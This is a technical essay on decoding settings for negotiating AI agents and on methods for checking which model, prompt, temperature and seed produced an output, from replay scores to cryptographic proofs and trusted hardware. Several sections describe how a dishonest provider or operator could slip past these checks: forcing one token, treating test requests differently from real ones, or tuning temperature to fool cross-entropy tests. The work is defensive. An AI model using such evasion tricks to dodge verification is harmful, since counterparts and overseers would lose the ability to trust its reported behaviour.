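The Qwen results come from *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026), which tested models whose weights had been compressed from 16 bits to 2. For the larger model, sampling cut the share of looping responses from 28.8% to 18.0% and the average response length from 10,248 tokens to 7,325. The 4.4-point gain in accuracy is less certain than the fall in looping, because it comes from one run at each setting. The test appears to have used MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, so the gain amounts to 22 problems. The smaller model looped in over 90% of its responses at either temperature, and sampling barely helped it.

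*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the DeepSeek and Llama models on 60 problems each, once with greedy decoding and three times with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The distilled DeepSeek model solved 57 of 60 (95%) with greedy decoding and 175 of 180 (97%) with sampling, which is too small a difference to mean much. Llama did somewhat worse with sampling.

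In *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026), Phi-4 had to express an arithmetic formula as a short story problem, without symbols, so that a model reading only the story could recover the formula. Accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 30.7% at 0.4, then much faster, to 13.9% at 1. At each temperature, five seeds gave nearly the same average accuracy, so the decline wasn't due to an unlucky seed. The decline was largest for complex formulas. Accuracy fell from 34.6% to 12.7% on formulas with five levels of nesting, but stayed between 53% and 63% on those with two.

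Looping explains much of the difference between these cases. If greedy decoding often makes a model loop, as it did with the compressed 32-billion-parameter Qwen, some randomness lets the model break out. Whether a model loops also depends on the problem. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looped in 49% of its responses to the contest problems, but it can't have looped often on puzzles that it solved 95% of the time.

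How much damage a wrong token does also matters. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens can correct a bad step later. Phi-4 wrote a short text without such reasoning, and one wrong word could change the formula. Suppose a story has 20 words that must all be right, and the model gives the right word a 95% probability each time. Greedy decoding gets all 20 right, while sampling at temperature 1 does so only 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the time.

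These are small or heavily compressed models. Operators can no longer run the same comparison on the newest Gemini and Claude models, which don't let them set the temperature. For a purchasing agent built on an open model, the results suggest that the agent should sample while it reasons about an offer and decode greedily when it writes a short command for other software.

Operators can also detect loops and interrupt them. Alimaskina and colleagues stopped the model when a 20-gram appeared at least four times within the last 1,024 tokens. If the model had already stated an answer, their program returned it. Otherwise, the uncompressed model solved the problem from the beginning. This raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.0% to 73.2%. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 17.2% to 74.2%, mostly because the uncompressed model took over. They tested the rule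 with sampling, but it doesn't require randomness, so an agent could use it with greedy decoding and remain deterministic.

Arthur's experiment also suggests that greedy decoding makes a run's token use less predictable. The number of reasoning tokens that GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, used on 160 questions had a standard deviation of 2,801 with greedy decoding and 224 with sampling. The sampled figures were averages of 25 runs per question, but averaging alone would reduce the spread by at most a factor of five, and here it was more than 12 times smaller. Averaging could explain the smaller gaps for the other two models.

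### Votes, retries and exploration

Many systems improve a model's answers by sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common conclusion, a method called self-consistency. Suppose an agent judges whether an offer is good and is right in 60% of independent samples. The majority of five samples is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. If the agent is right only 40% of the time, voting makes it less accurate, and the majority of 25 is right 15% of the time.

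Greedy decoding makes voting across repeated runs useless because every run gives the same answer. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, report that self-consistency and tree-of-thought, a method that explores several branches of reasoning, "degrade sharply" when the model has to be deterministic. They conclude that exact repeatability shouldn't be the default aim, but their definition of it rules out sampling. An agent that samples with known seeds can explore many lines of reasoning and still produce exactly the same output on every rerun, so their argument counts against greedy decoding more than against determinism.

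An operator could therefore publish a rule that includes voting:

1. Run the agent on the offer at temperature 0.6 with each of five listed seeds.
2. Stop any run that loops or exceeds 8,000 tokens, and count it as a vote to refuse.
3. Take the action with the most votes.
4. If actions tie, refuse the offer.

A seller with a copy of the agent can follow the same steps and get the same result. At a cent a run, the five runs cost each side five cents. The rule for ties matters even with an odd number of seeds, because the votes of an agent that can accept, refuse or wait could split two, two and one.

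Voting also helps a seller who doesn't know the seeds. An action that comes up in 90% of samples wins a majority vote of five samples 99% of the time. But voting has little effect when the choice is nearly even, raising a 51% chance to only 52%. An operator who promises odds must therefore state the odds for the final vote rather than for a single run.

Hardware differences are more likely to change the result when the vote is close. Suppose each run has an independent 5% chance of giving a different answer on another type of GPU. With two possible actions, a four-to-one vote would be reversed about 1% of the time and a three-to-two vote about 13% of the time. The seller can see how close the vote was on its own copy and treat a narrow result with more caution.

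Retrying is another way to benefit from randomness, if failures can be detected. A coding agent that passes its tests in 60% of independent attempts will pass at least once in three attempts 94% of the time. A greedy agent that fails and starts again from the same input will fail again. It may do better if the failed attempt stays in its context, because that changes the input, but this isn't always enough. During the walks in Pipis and colleagues' artificial task, the model's own earlier text included every failed attempt, yet the model still usually favored the same branch.

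A published rule can allow retries by listing the seeds in order and moving to the next one only after a failure that both sides can check, such as a failed test. If the operator decides what counts as failure, it can reject any answer it doesn't like and try the next seed.

Greedy decoding hurts output quality most when a task requires trying options whose value the agent doesn't know. Pipis and colleagues also trained a model on walks that sometimes took a wrong branch before returning. On the harder task, this model's accuracy was near zero under greedy decoding and about 72% at temperature 1. A company whose agents all use greedy decoding has the same problem on a larger scale, because agents given the same request will all contact the same supplier first. Sampling with a different listed seed for each agent would vary their choices while keeping each choice repeatable.

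### Fixing only the decision

An operator can sample the agent's reasoning and decode only the final decision greedily. This keeps the benefits of sampling during the reasoning and prevents the agent from choosing an unlikely final token, but it removes little of the uncertainty about the action. Suppose the reasoning leads to accepting a seller's offer in 80% of runs, and a sampled final token matches the reasoning 95% of the time. The agent then accepts 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). With a greedy final token it accepts 80% of the time, and the seller still can't tell in advance which runs those will be.

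Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that a model's answer is often fixed well before the final token. They used nine models' internal calculations to estimate when each had computed the right answer, and compared this with the written reasoning. In 314 responses that continued after the answer seemed fixed, it never changed in the later steps. Replacing one of those steps with text from another problem barely changed accuracy. The extra text was most clearly unnecessary on tasks with simple answers, and less clearly so on long calculations. When the answer forms early, decoding the last token greedily happens too late to make the agent predictable.

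Fixing the decision step is more useful for checking an agent afterwards. If the operator hands over the reasoning, the seller can feed it to a copy of the agent and confirm that the copy makes the same decision. This check needs only a few tokens of output, so rounding differences rarely affect it. But the seller can't tell whether the operator generated ten pieces of reasoning and kept the one it liked.

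The agent could instead do its reasoning before the negotiation begins. It might study the market at temperature 1, with as many samples and votes as the operator wants, and write a short policy that sets a price limit and minimum quality. The operator then fixes the policy, puts it in the agent's prompt and has the agent answer each offer greedily, without further reasoning. A seller who has the policy and a copy of the agent can predict every answer. But the agent can't reason about an offer that the policy doesn't cover, such as a lower price in exchange for late delivery, so its answer will be predictable but may be poor.

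An agent that samples all its output with a committed seed can still reason about new offers, vote and retry under the published rule, and its average quality is the same as with ordinary sampling. The seller knows only the odds of each action until the operator reveals the seed. Even then, a seller with a different type of GPU may not be able to reproduce a decision that followed thousands of tokens of reasoning.

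## How a counterpart can check which decoding was used

A seller can check an agent's reasoning without regenerating it. The seller runs the agent's text through a copy of the model and checks whether the promised settings would produce each token from the ones before it. This tolerates differences between machines much better than a rerun does, because the seller checks every token against the agent's own preceding text, so a mismatch on one token doesn't change the text used to check the next.

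### What there is to check

Suppose an operator says that its agent runs a certain model on a certain prompt, at temperature 1 and with an agreed seed. The statement could be false in several ways:

- The weights may belong to a smaller model, or the provider may have compressed them.
- The prompt may differ from the published one, or the context may include a false tool result.
- The temperature or a filter such as top-p may have another value.
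- The seed may not be the agreed one.
- The operator may act on a different output from the one it shows.

Researchers built most checking tools for customers who suspect that a provider is serving a cheaper model than it advertises. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the usual shortcuts, such as heavier compression and skipped layers, which save the provider money. An operator that wants to escape a commitment could instead run the right model with the wrong seed. This saves no money, but it can turn an acceptance into a refusal, and a tool that checks only the weights would miss it.

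Checking the model's computation can't show what the operator does with the output. The seller can reduce this problem with a contract that releases payment only according to the output that passed the check. The check also may not cover everything the agent read. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing cryptographic proofs cover a single run of the model, while a dishonest provider could invent tool results to steer the agent's next step.

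### Before the action or after it

The seller can forecast what the agent will do or audit whether it followed the stated procedure. To forecast, the seller needs the weights, the prompt and the seed in advance, and has to generate the reply one token at a time. If one token differs from the agent's, the rest of the reply can differ too.

The seller can receive the seed afterwards for an audit, as in the inspection protocol. The text already exists, so the model can process all of it in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. But an audit comes too late to change the seller's own move, so it helps only if the seller can still claim a penalty or refuse to deal with the operator again.

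### Replaying the text with the same noise

Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", is an audit for agents that sample with a known seed. It works as follows:

1. The seller feeds the prompt and the agent's whole reply into its own copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position in one pass.
2. At each position, the seller generates the noise from the agreed seed, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logits.
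3. The token with the highest total is the one the seller expected.
4. The seller subtracts the total of the token the agent actually wrote from the total of the expected token.
5. The seller averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be honest.

If e is the expected token and c is the claimed one, the score for one position is

shortfall = [z(e) + T · g(e)] − [z(c) + T · g(c)]

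where z is the logit on the seller's machine, g the noise and T the temperature. The shortfall is zero if the tokens match. If the filters should have excluded the claimed token, the shortfall is infinite, so the method replaces it with a fixed maximum.

The purchasing agent's logits were 2.0 for "accept", 1.5 for "reject" and 0 for "wait", and its seed gave noise of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. If the seller's GPU rounds differently, the seller might get logits of 2.01, 1.49 and 0. At temperature 1, adding the noise gives totals of 2.11, 2.39 and 0.3, so the seller expects "reject". The shortfall is 0 if the agent wrote "reject" and 0.28 (2.39 − 2.11) if it wrote "accept". In the second case, the operator could have used another seed, or the right seed at temperature 0.5, where "accept" has the highest total.

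Two machines that both follow the agreed decoding can also get different results, but usually by a very small margin. With noise of 0.39 for "accept", the agent would still reject the offer, by 2.40 to 2.39, while the seller's copy would accept it by the same margin, giving a shortfall of 0.01.

### How well the replay works

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in nine configurations, with up to 512 tokens per answer and about a million tokens per configuration. Some configurations were honest but used different GPUs or software, and others had one deliberate fault. The checks ran on Nvidia H200 GPUs.

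The table gives the share of tokens that matched and the average shortfall for two of the models. The averages leave out tokens that the filters should have excluded.

| What the provider ran | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Shortfall | Qwen3-30B-A3B: match | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct settings, H200 | 99% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Correct settings, A100 | 99% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 0.00 | 99% | 0.00 |
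| Four-bit weights | 92% | 0.04 | 93% | 0.05 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.51 | 85% | 0.27 |

Even with the wrong seed, at least three quarters of tokens matched, because most tokens are so likely that the sampling noise makes no difference. Where tokens differed, the shortfalls were large. The check therefore detected a wrong seed or four-bit weights within 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler faults, such as storing the model's intermediate results in eight bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

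Temperature was harder to check. A model run at too high a temperature sometimes picks a token that the correct settings exclude. For Llama, this happened with 0.85% of tokens at temperature 1.1, compared with 0.04% at the correct temperature, and a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between GPU types hid the effect of the wrong temperature. Output from an A100 at the correct temperature had a higher average shortfall than output from an H200 at the wrong one, as the table shows. When the test allowed for variation across both GPU types, it did no better than chance at a false alarm rate of 1%, even with 10,000 tokens. It worked again once the provider and checker used the same hardware and software.

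A supplier who wants to know whether an agent samples at temperature 1.0 or 1.1 should therefore insist on matching machines. In the inspection game, the difference would barely matter, because the two logits are only 0.04 apart and the odds stay close to even at either temperature. It matters more for an action that should be rare. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking one of two actions at temperature 1.0, the chance rises to about 1.5% at 1.1.

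### One forced token

These results concern faults that affect a whole batch of text, but an operator that wants a particular decision may need to change only one token.

If the decision is the only token, the seller can check its shortfall directly. Suppose the agreed seed gives "inspect" a total of 2.86 and "skip" 2.20, but the operator reports "skip", a shortfall of 0.66. In the honest runs of Llama, fewer than one token in 1,000 fell short by that much, not counting those excluded by the filters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100, almost one in 100 did. These rates include many tokens with no plausible alternative, so honest disagreements must be more common when a decision has more than one plausible option. A shortfall of 0.66 is still reason for the seller to ask for a second replay on the operator's type of GPU.

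A single changed token is harder to detect in a long piece of reasoning. An operator could replace one token at a point where the argument could go either way, then let the model generate the rest with the agreed decoding. If that token has a shortfall of 1, it raises the average shortfall of a 500-token reply by only 0.002. The seller could check the largest shortfall instead, but unaltered replies sometimes contain one that large too. For Llama, the rate was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 tokens, so an unaltered 500-token reply has a 5% to 39% chance of containing at least one.

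Karvonen and colleagues tested something similar by making a model ignore its logits 1% of the time and choose at random between the two most likely tokens. On mixed hardware, they could not detect this in Qwen3-30B-A3B from the average shortfall. A score that counted only the largest shortfalls detected it reliably, but it needed 10,000 tokens, more than a seller with one short reply has. Exact arithmetic would solve the problem, since any mismatch would then be a fault.

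### Spot checks at temperature zero

Greedy decoding uses no random noise, so the shortfall is the highest logit minus the logit of the claimed token, and the seller doesn't need a seed to check it. The seller can send test requests to any provider that offers an open model at temperature zero, then replay the answers on its own copy of the model.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this in November 2025 on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each the same 2,000 prompts and collected about 500,000 tokens. Groq's scores were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's matched the eight-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of their difference. The check is therefore sensitive to the prompt as well as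 the weights, but a high score alone isn't enough to tell which is wrong.

A dishonest provider can pass a test by running the right model only when a request specifies temperature zero. An operator could likewise answer obvious test offers honestly and use another prompt for real ones. If the agent is supposed to decode greedily in its real dealings, the seller should replay those instead of sending tests. Any real dealing could then be checked, so the operator can't tell which requests it needs to answer honestly.

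Many commercial models can't be tested this way. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) surveyed 205 models and found 33 with no temperature control. Of these, 27 were from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Google. A further 25 didn't accept a seed.

### Statistical tests without a seed

If the seller has the weights but not the seed, it can measure how surprising the agent's tokens are, usually with cross-entropy. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the seller's copy of the model gives each claimed token. Cross-entropy responds directly to temperature. For Llama, it rose from 0.50 to 0.62 when the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.1. It also detected the change in Qwen3-30B-A3B that Token-DiFR missed on mixed hardware.

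However, a provider can manipulate this average. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a compressed model, which made its output less surprising, until its cross-entropy matched that of the correct model. Detection based on cross-entropy then fell nearly to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. A seller that can use both methods should do so.

Model equality testing works without the weights or the probabilities. The tester collects replies from the service and from a trusted source, then checks whether the two sets of text differ by more than chance would explain. Song cites evidence that the method fails if the provider substitutes another model in 20% of cases or fewer.

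The rank-based uniformity test uses a local copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester gets one reply from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then finds where the service's token ranks within the copy's probabilities. If both follow the same distribution, the ranks should be evenly spread. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test couldn't reliably distinguish eight-bit weights from uncompressed ones.

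Such tests, like counting inspections, can support a claim about an agent's general odds, but they can't show that the agent used the promised draw for a particular delivery.

### Fingerprints of the calculation

Other methods check a model's activations, the values each layer produces as the model processes text. In TOPLOC, the provider records the 128 largest values from the last layer and where they occur, and sends them in a compact code. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, according to Song.

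Karvonen and colleagues developed an alternative called Activation-DiFR. Both sides use a shared random seed to generate the same projection, which reduces thousands of activations to a few numbers. The score is the distance ‖Pa − Pâ‖, where a is the provider's list of activations, â is the checker's, and P is the projection. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large difference between the original lists normally gives a large score. Activation-DiFR detected four-bit weights almost perfectly with two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed about 300. It also needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

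Neither fingerprint shows how the tokens were chosen. An operator could write "I reject this offer" by hand, run that sentence through the correct model and send genuine activations. The seller would learn that the model had processed the sentence, but not that the model had written it. Fingerprints are therefore useful for a decoding commitment only alongside a check of the sampling. The seller could use a fingerprint to confirm the weights from a few tokens, then use the seed to check the decision.

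*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way for a client to check activations without holding the model. The provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals those along a path through the network, and the client compares the revealed values with a commitment to the weights. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. The method is this fast because it replaces the full cryptographic guarantee with an assumption, supported by experiments, that the values of different models can be told apart.

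### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given output, and the checker doesn't have to repeat the calculation. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the hidden inputs, such as the weights. A cryptographic proof is the strongest kind of evidence a counterpart could get from a provider it doesn't trust.

Until recently, proving a model's computation took too long to be practical. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens, which assumes a separate proof for each token. But once the text exists, one pass can cover all of it, as in a replay. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 33.6 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 tokens, or about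 0.03 seconds per token. This was still 341 times as long as running the model without a proof.

Solberg's Sable proves the sampling too, including the seed and the rule for when to stop. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. At that ratio, proving a purchasing decision that costs one cent to compute would cost 41 to 50 cents, which is reasonable when the order is a truckload of parts.

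Sable avoids rounding disputes by replacing the model's ordinary arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic. The provider has to serve this version because the proof doesn't cover the original. On one standard set of texts, the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. The checker doesn't need the weights, but each proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Proofs also leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits open models.

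Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that its responses came from that model, without revealing the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports that FlashProve handled a model with 400 billion parameters, but that a proof normally covers only one greedily chosen token and doesn't check sampling. Song, however, describes FlashProve as covering fixed-seed decoding as well. A proof of one greedy token is enough if that token states the agent's decision, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the preceding reasoning.

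Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, is meant for closed models as companies run them, with ordinary arithmetic and hidden prompts. The provider commits to the weights, the prompts and the sampling rule, and a proof then checks randomly chosen parts of each response. By default, a provider could break the sampling rule for just under half of the tokens and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires more than six times as many checks. The system doesn't aim to catch small changes to the output or a provider that searches for a convenient random number, and its first version doesn't cover sampling settings chosen by the user. It could therefore show a seller that the advertised model generated most of a response, but a provider could force a single decision and still pass.

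Other methods that check only a sample can also miss a false calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the calculation of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 blocks, always proves two of them, and picks three more at random from the other 161. A false block among those 161 has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of being checked.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) instead selects whole requests at random. In its example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check catches a false response only 1% of the time. The chance of catching the provider in any one audit is 0.1%, so it takes

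log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

audits to catch it with 95% probability. This is very little work for a service with billions of requests a day. A supplier that makes 20 deliveries a year can't use the method on its own, but it could rely on an auditor that checks the provider on behalf of everyone.

### Exact re-execution

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) replaces proofs with a rerun whose output must match exactly. Each request specifies the software, GPU type, decoding method and seed, and can include hashes of outside documents. The provider runs the request, signs a receipt with hashes of the request and output, and publishes an encrypted copy of both. Anyone can dispute the result within a fixed period. If someone does, a group of verifiers reruns the request and votes on whether the bytes are identical. The provider loses a deposit unless at least two thirds vote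 that they are.

The engineers ran 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with H100 GPUs, and all 10,000 runs matched. The match rate was 100% on the same type of GPU, even when the number of GPUs differed, and 0% between an A100 and an H100.

The zero overstates how much the outputs differed, because the engineers compared a single hash of the prompt, logits and tokens. A difference of one ten-millionth in a logit was enough for a mismatch even if the text was identical. EigenCloud, the company behind EigenAI, says in its post *Deterministic Inference Is Here* that the difference between GPU types is "physics" and that engineers can't remove it. However, Alves and colleagues attribute it mainly to how software schedules the work, and kernels by Cooper, Jeong and colleagues produced nearly identical text on three GPU types. For now, EigenAI requires providers and verifiers to use the same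 type.

EigenCloud says that making the model's output exactly repeatable adds about 1.8% to the time a reply takes. Checking usually adds little computation, because results are rerun only when somebody audits or disputes them. One honest verifier can detect fraud, as the company says, but the penalty depends on the vote, so Alves and colleagues assume that at least two thirds of the money verifiers stake belongs to honest ones.

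An agent's operator would normally send the request to EigenAI and so choose the seed. A receipt shows that the output belongs to the stated seed, but not how many other seeds the operator tried, so the two sides still need to fix the seed jointly or take it from a beacon. Privacy is another concern for an operator with a secret price limit. According to the design, the provider never sees the unencrypted request, yet the provider runs the model on that request and encrypts it afterwards.

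Verde, another system based on reruns, gives the same job to several providers and settles any disagreement between them. Song notes that Verde needs at least one honest provider and that its reproducible software slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors and GPUs can run software in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation. A seller can compare this hash with the hash of software it has inspected, without seeing the weights or the prompt. EigenAI's verifiers use such hardware to rerun private requests.

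Attestation can show which decoding was used only if the program has the temperature and seed built in or includes them in a signed record with the output. If these settings arrive with each request, the program's hash doesn't reveal them. The program could also draw its own seed and refuse to answer the same offer twice. But an operator might restart the machine and erase the program's memory of the first answer, so the record of offers already answered should be kept elsewhere.

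The protection reduces throughput by 2.9% on an H100 handling 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with one request at a time, according to Song. The seller also has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the device. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's security claims for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters if the operator owns the machine and a lot of money depends on the agent's answer.

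### Closed models need an intermediary

Replay requires the model's weights, whether the seller uses Token-DiFR, cross-entropy or an exact rerun. If the agent runs on a closed model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, someone with access to the weights has to do the replay or provide other evidence.

The model's provider is the obvious party to do the checking. Karvonen and colleagues note that providers can use their methods to check their own traffic. A provider could also sign a receipt that lists the model, a hash of the prompt, the sampling settings and the output. Song dismisses signed receipts because they come from the party under suspicion. This is a good objection when a customer suspects the provider of serving a cheaper model. But when a seller suspects a buyer, the provider usually has no stake in the price of machine parts, so its receipt is much more credible. The receipt would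 need to include an order number, and the provider would have to refuse to issue a second receipt for the same order. Otherwise, the operator could collect ten answers and show only the best.

The seller could also use an independent auditor to whom the provider gives access, attested hardware, or a zero-knowledge proof. These differ in what they establish about decoding and in whom the seller has to trust:

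| Method | What it can show | What the counterpart needs | Whom or what it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The text as a whole fits the promised weights, prompt, temperature and seed | Weights, prompt, seed and preferably the same type of GPU | Its own copy and the source of the seed |
| Greedy spot check | Test replies fit the promised weights and prompt | Weights and a service that accepts temperature zero | The provider, to treat real requests like tests |
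| Model equality testing | Replies resemble those of the promised model on average | Many replies from both | The source of the comparison replies |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Tokens follow the promised probabilities on average | Weights and about 100 replies of its own per prompt | Its own copy |
| TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR | The promised weights processed the text | Weights, text and fingerprints | The operator, for how it chose the tokens |
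| Sable | Every token follows from the whole-number model, the prompt and the seed | A proof and a commitment to the weights | Cryptography and the source of the seed |
| FlashProve-Next | Most of the calculation and tokens follow the committed rules | A proof and a commitment to the model | Cryptography, and the provider for small deviations |
| EigenAI | A rerun of the stated request gives the same bytes | A receipt, and a dispute before the deadline | Verifiers with two thirds of the stake, and trusted hardware |
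| Hardware attestation | Approved software produced the output | A signed attestation and the software's hash | The chip's maker and the physical security of the machine |
| Provider's receipt | The provider's record of the model, prompt, settings and output | The receipt | The provider |

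## What a commitment is worth when checks are imperfect

Most checks on an agent's decoding leave some room for error. A replay on another type of GPU can give a different answer, and a statistical test can miss a small deviation. In theory, even a tiny error in what the follower sees can eliminate the leader's advantage, though later work showed that this depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

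### When the follower may see the wrong move

The inspection game, with its payoffs changed, illustrates the problem. An operator sets its agent to either inspect a delivery or skip the inspection. The supplier runs its own copy of the agent to find out which, then ships good or cheap parts. The table lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Supplier ships good parts | Supplier ships cheap parts |
|---|---|---|
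| Agent inspects | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Agent skips the inspection | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Inspecting still lowers the agent's payoff by 1, whatever the supplier ships. The supplier still does best by sending good parts to an agent that inspects and cheap parts to one that doesn't. If the replay is always right, the operator gets 5 if it has the agent inspect and 4 if it has the agent skip inspection, so it chooses inspection.

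Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, used these payoffs to show what happens when the follower sees the leader's move with a slight error. Suppose the replay is wrong 1% of the time, and the supplier believes that the agent always inspects. If a replay shows the agent skipping, the supplier will conclude that the replay was wrong and ship good parts anyway. The operator can then switch the agent to skipping and earn 6, so always inspecting can't be an equilibrium.

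Always skipping inspection is an equilibrium, and the only one in pure strategies. The supplier expects the agent to skip, treats any replay that shows an inspection as an error, and ships cheap parts. The operator earns 4, the same as if the supplier saw nothing, and would get 3 by switching to inspecting. This holds even if the error rate is one in a million, because a supplier who is already certain of the agent's move ignores the evidence.

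### Why the advantage can survive

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. The game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which the leader does almost as well as with perfect observation.

Let ε be the error rate of the replay and p the probability that the operator sets the agent to inspect. When a replay shows "skip", either the agent inspects and the replay is wrong, with probability pε, or the agent skips and the replay is right, with probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). Shipping the wrong parts costs the supplier 1 in both cases, so it is indifferent when the two probabilities are equal, which happens at p = 1 − ε. The supplier ships good parts whenever the replay shows "inspect". After "skip", it ships them with probability

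(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε)

which makes the operator indifferent too. The operator then earns 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε).

With a 1% error, the agent inspects 99% of the time and the operator earns 4.99. With a 10% error, the operator earns 4.88. Because the agent sometimes skips the inspection, the supplier has a reason to take the replay seriously. Turocy (2016) calculated in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* that this equilibrium exists when the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. He also found a third equilibrium, in which the agent rarely inspects.

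Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a selection theory that picks the one close to full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied populations of players who adjust their strategies over time, and found that most kinds of adjustment can lead to the outcome without commitment. In one class of models, where players sometimes try a strategy at random, a population larger than 1/ε (100 players at a 1% error) almost always reaches that outcome if such experiments are rare enough. Operators who tune their agents by copying whatever has worked well might reach it too.

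When people played for money, leaders mostly kept their advantage. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a game with the same incentives for five rounds, with a new partner each time. In the last round, 19 of 20 leaders chose the committing action when the signal had a 1% error, and 14 of 20 did when it had a 10% error. With no error, 14 of 20 also did, and the researchers suspected that those players had become bored. Followers who received the signal for the committing action acted against it in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on followers taking the signal at face value.

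Learning took time, however. In the first round with a 10% error, 13 of 20 leaders didn't commit. An operator that deals with a supplier only once can't assume the supplier has had this practice.

The result also extends beyond two players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, unless certain payoffs happen to coincide, small errors always approximately preserve at least one of the outcomes that backward induction predicts without errors. That outcome may not be the one a particular leader wants.

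### Paying for a replay

A supplier can also decide not to replay the agent. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) studies followers who can see the leader's move exactly, but only if they pay. The conclusions match those for noisy signals. In pure strategies, the leader's advantage disappears at any positive price, because a follower who is already certain of the leader's move won't pay to see it. Mixed strategies restore the advantage if the price is low enough.

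Suppose a replay costs the supplier 0.1 in the game above. In the mixed equilibrium, the agent inspects 90% of the time. The supplier replays half of the time and otherwise ships good parts without looking. Its expected payoffs are:

- Ship good parts without looking: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1
- Replay first: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 = 2.1

The operator gets 5 if the agent inspects. If the agent skips, the operator gets 6 or 4 with equal probability, which also averages 5. The operator therefore keeps the full value of its commitment.

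Várdy's model better fits a counterpart that predicts an agent by replaying it. The counterpart chooses whether to run the copy, pays for the computing time, and gets an exact answer if it has the same inputs, software and hardware. Kovařík and colleagues likewise compare simulation to a follower paying to see the leader's commitment, and their trust game has the same kind of mixed equilibrium. Bagwell's model covers the remaining case, in which the seller's machine differs from the operator's and some replays come out wrong.

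A seller can often reduce that error by renting the same type of GPU that the operator uses. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) analysed followers who can buy a more precise signal and found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

Neither model covers an operator that falsifies the replay, for example by swapping the agent afterwards. If the supplier trusts the replay and the operator can make a skipping agent look like an inspecting one with probability h, skipping earns 4 + 2h, which exceeds 5 when h is above one half.

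In this game, the supplier gets 4 if the commitment fails and about 2 if it works, so it would like to be known for never running replays. In the trust game, the counterpart gains from the commitment, so it wants to run them. An operator can therefore rely on replay more safely when both sides benefit from the agent being predictable.

### When the leader has a single best move

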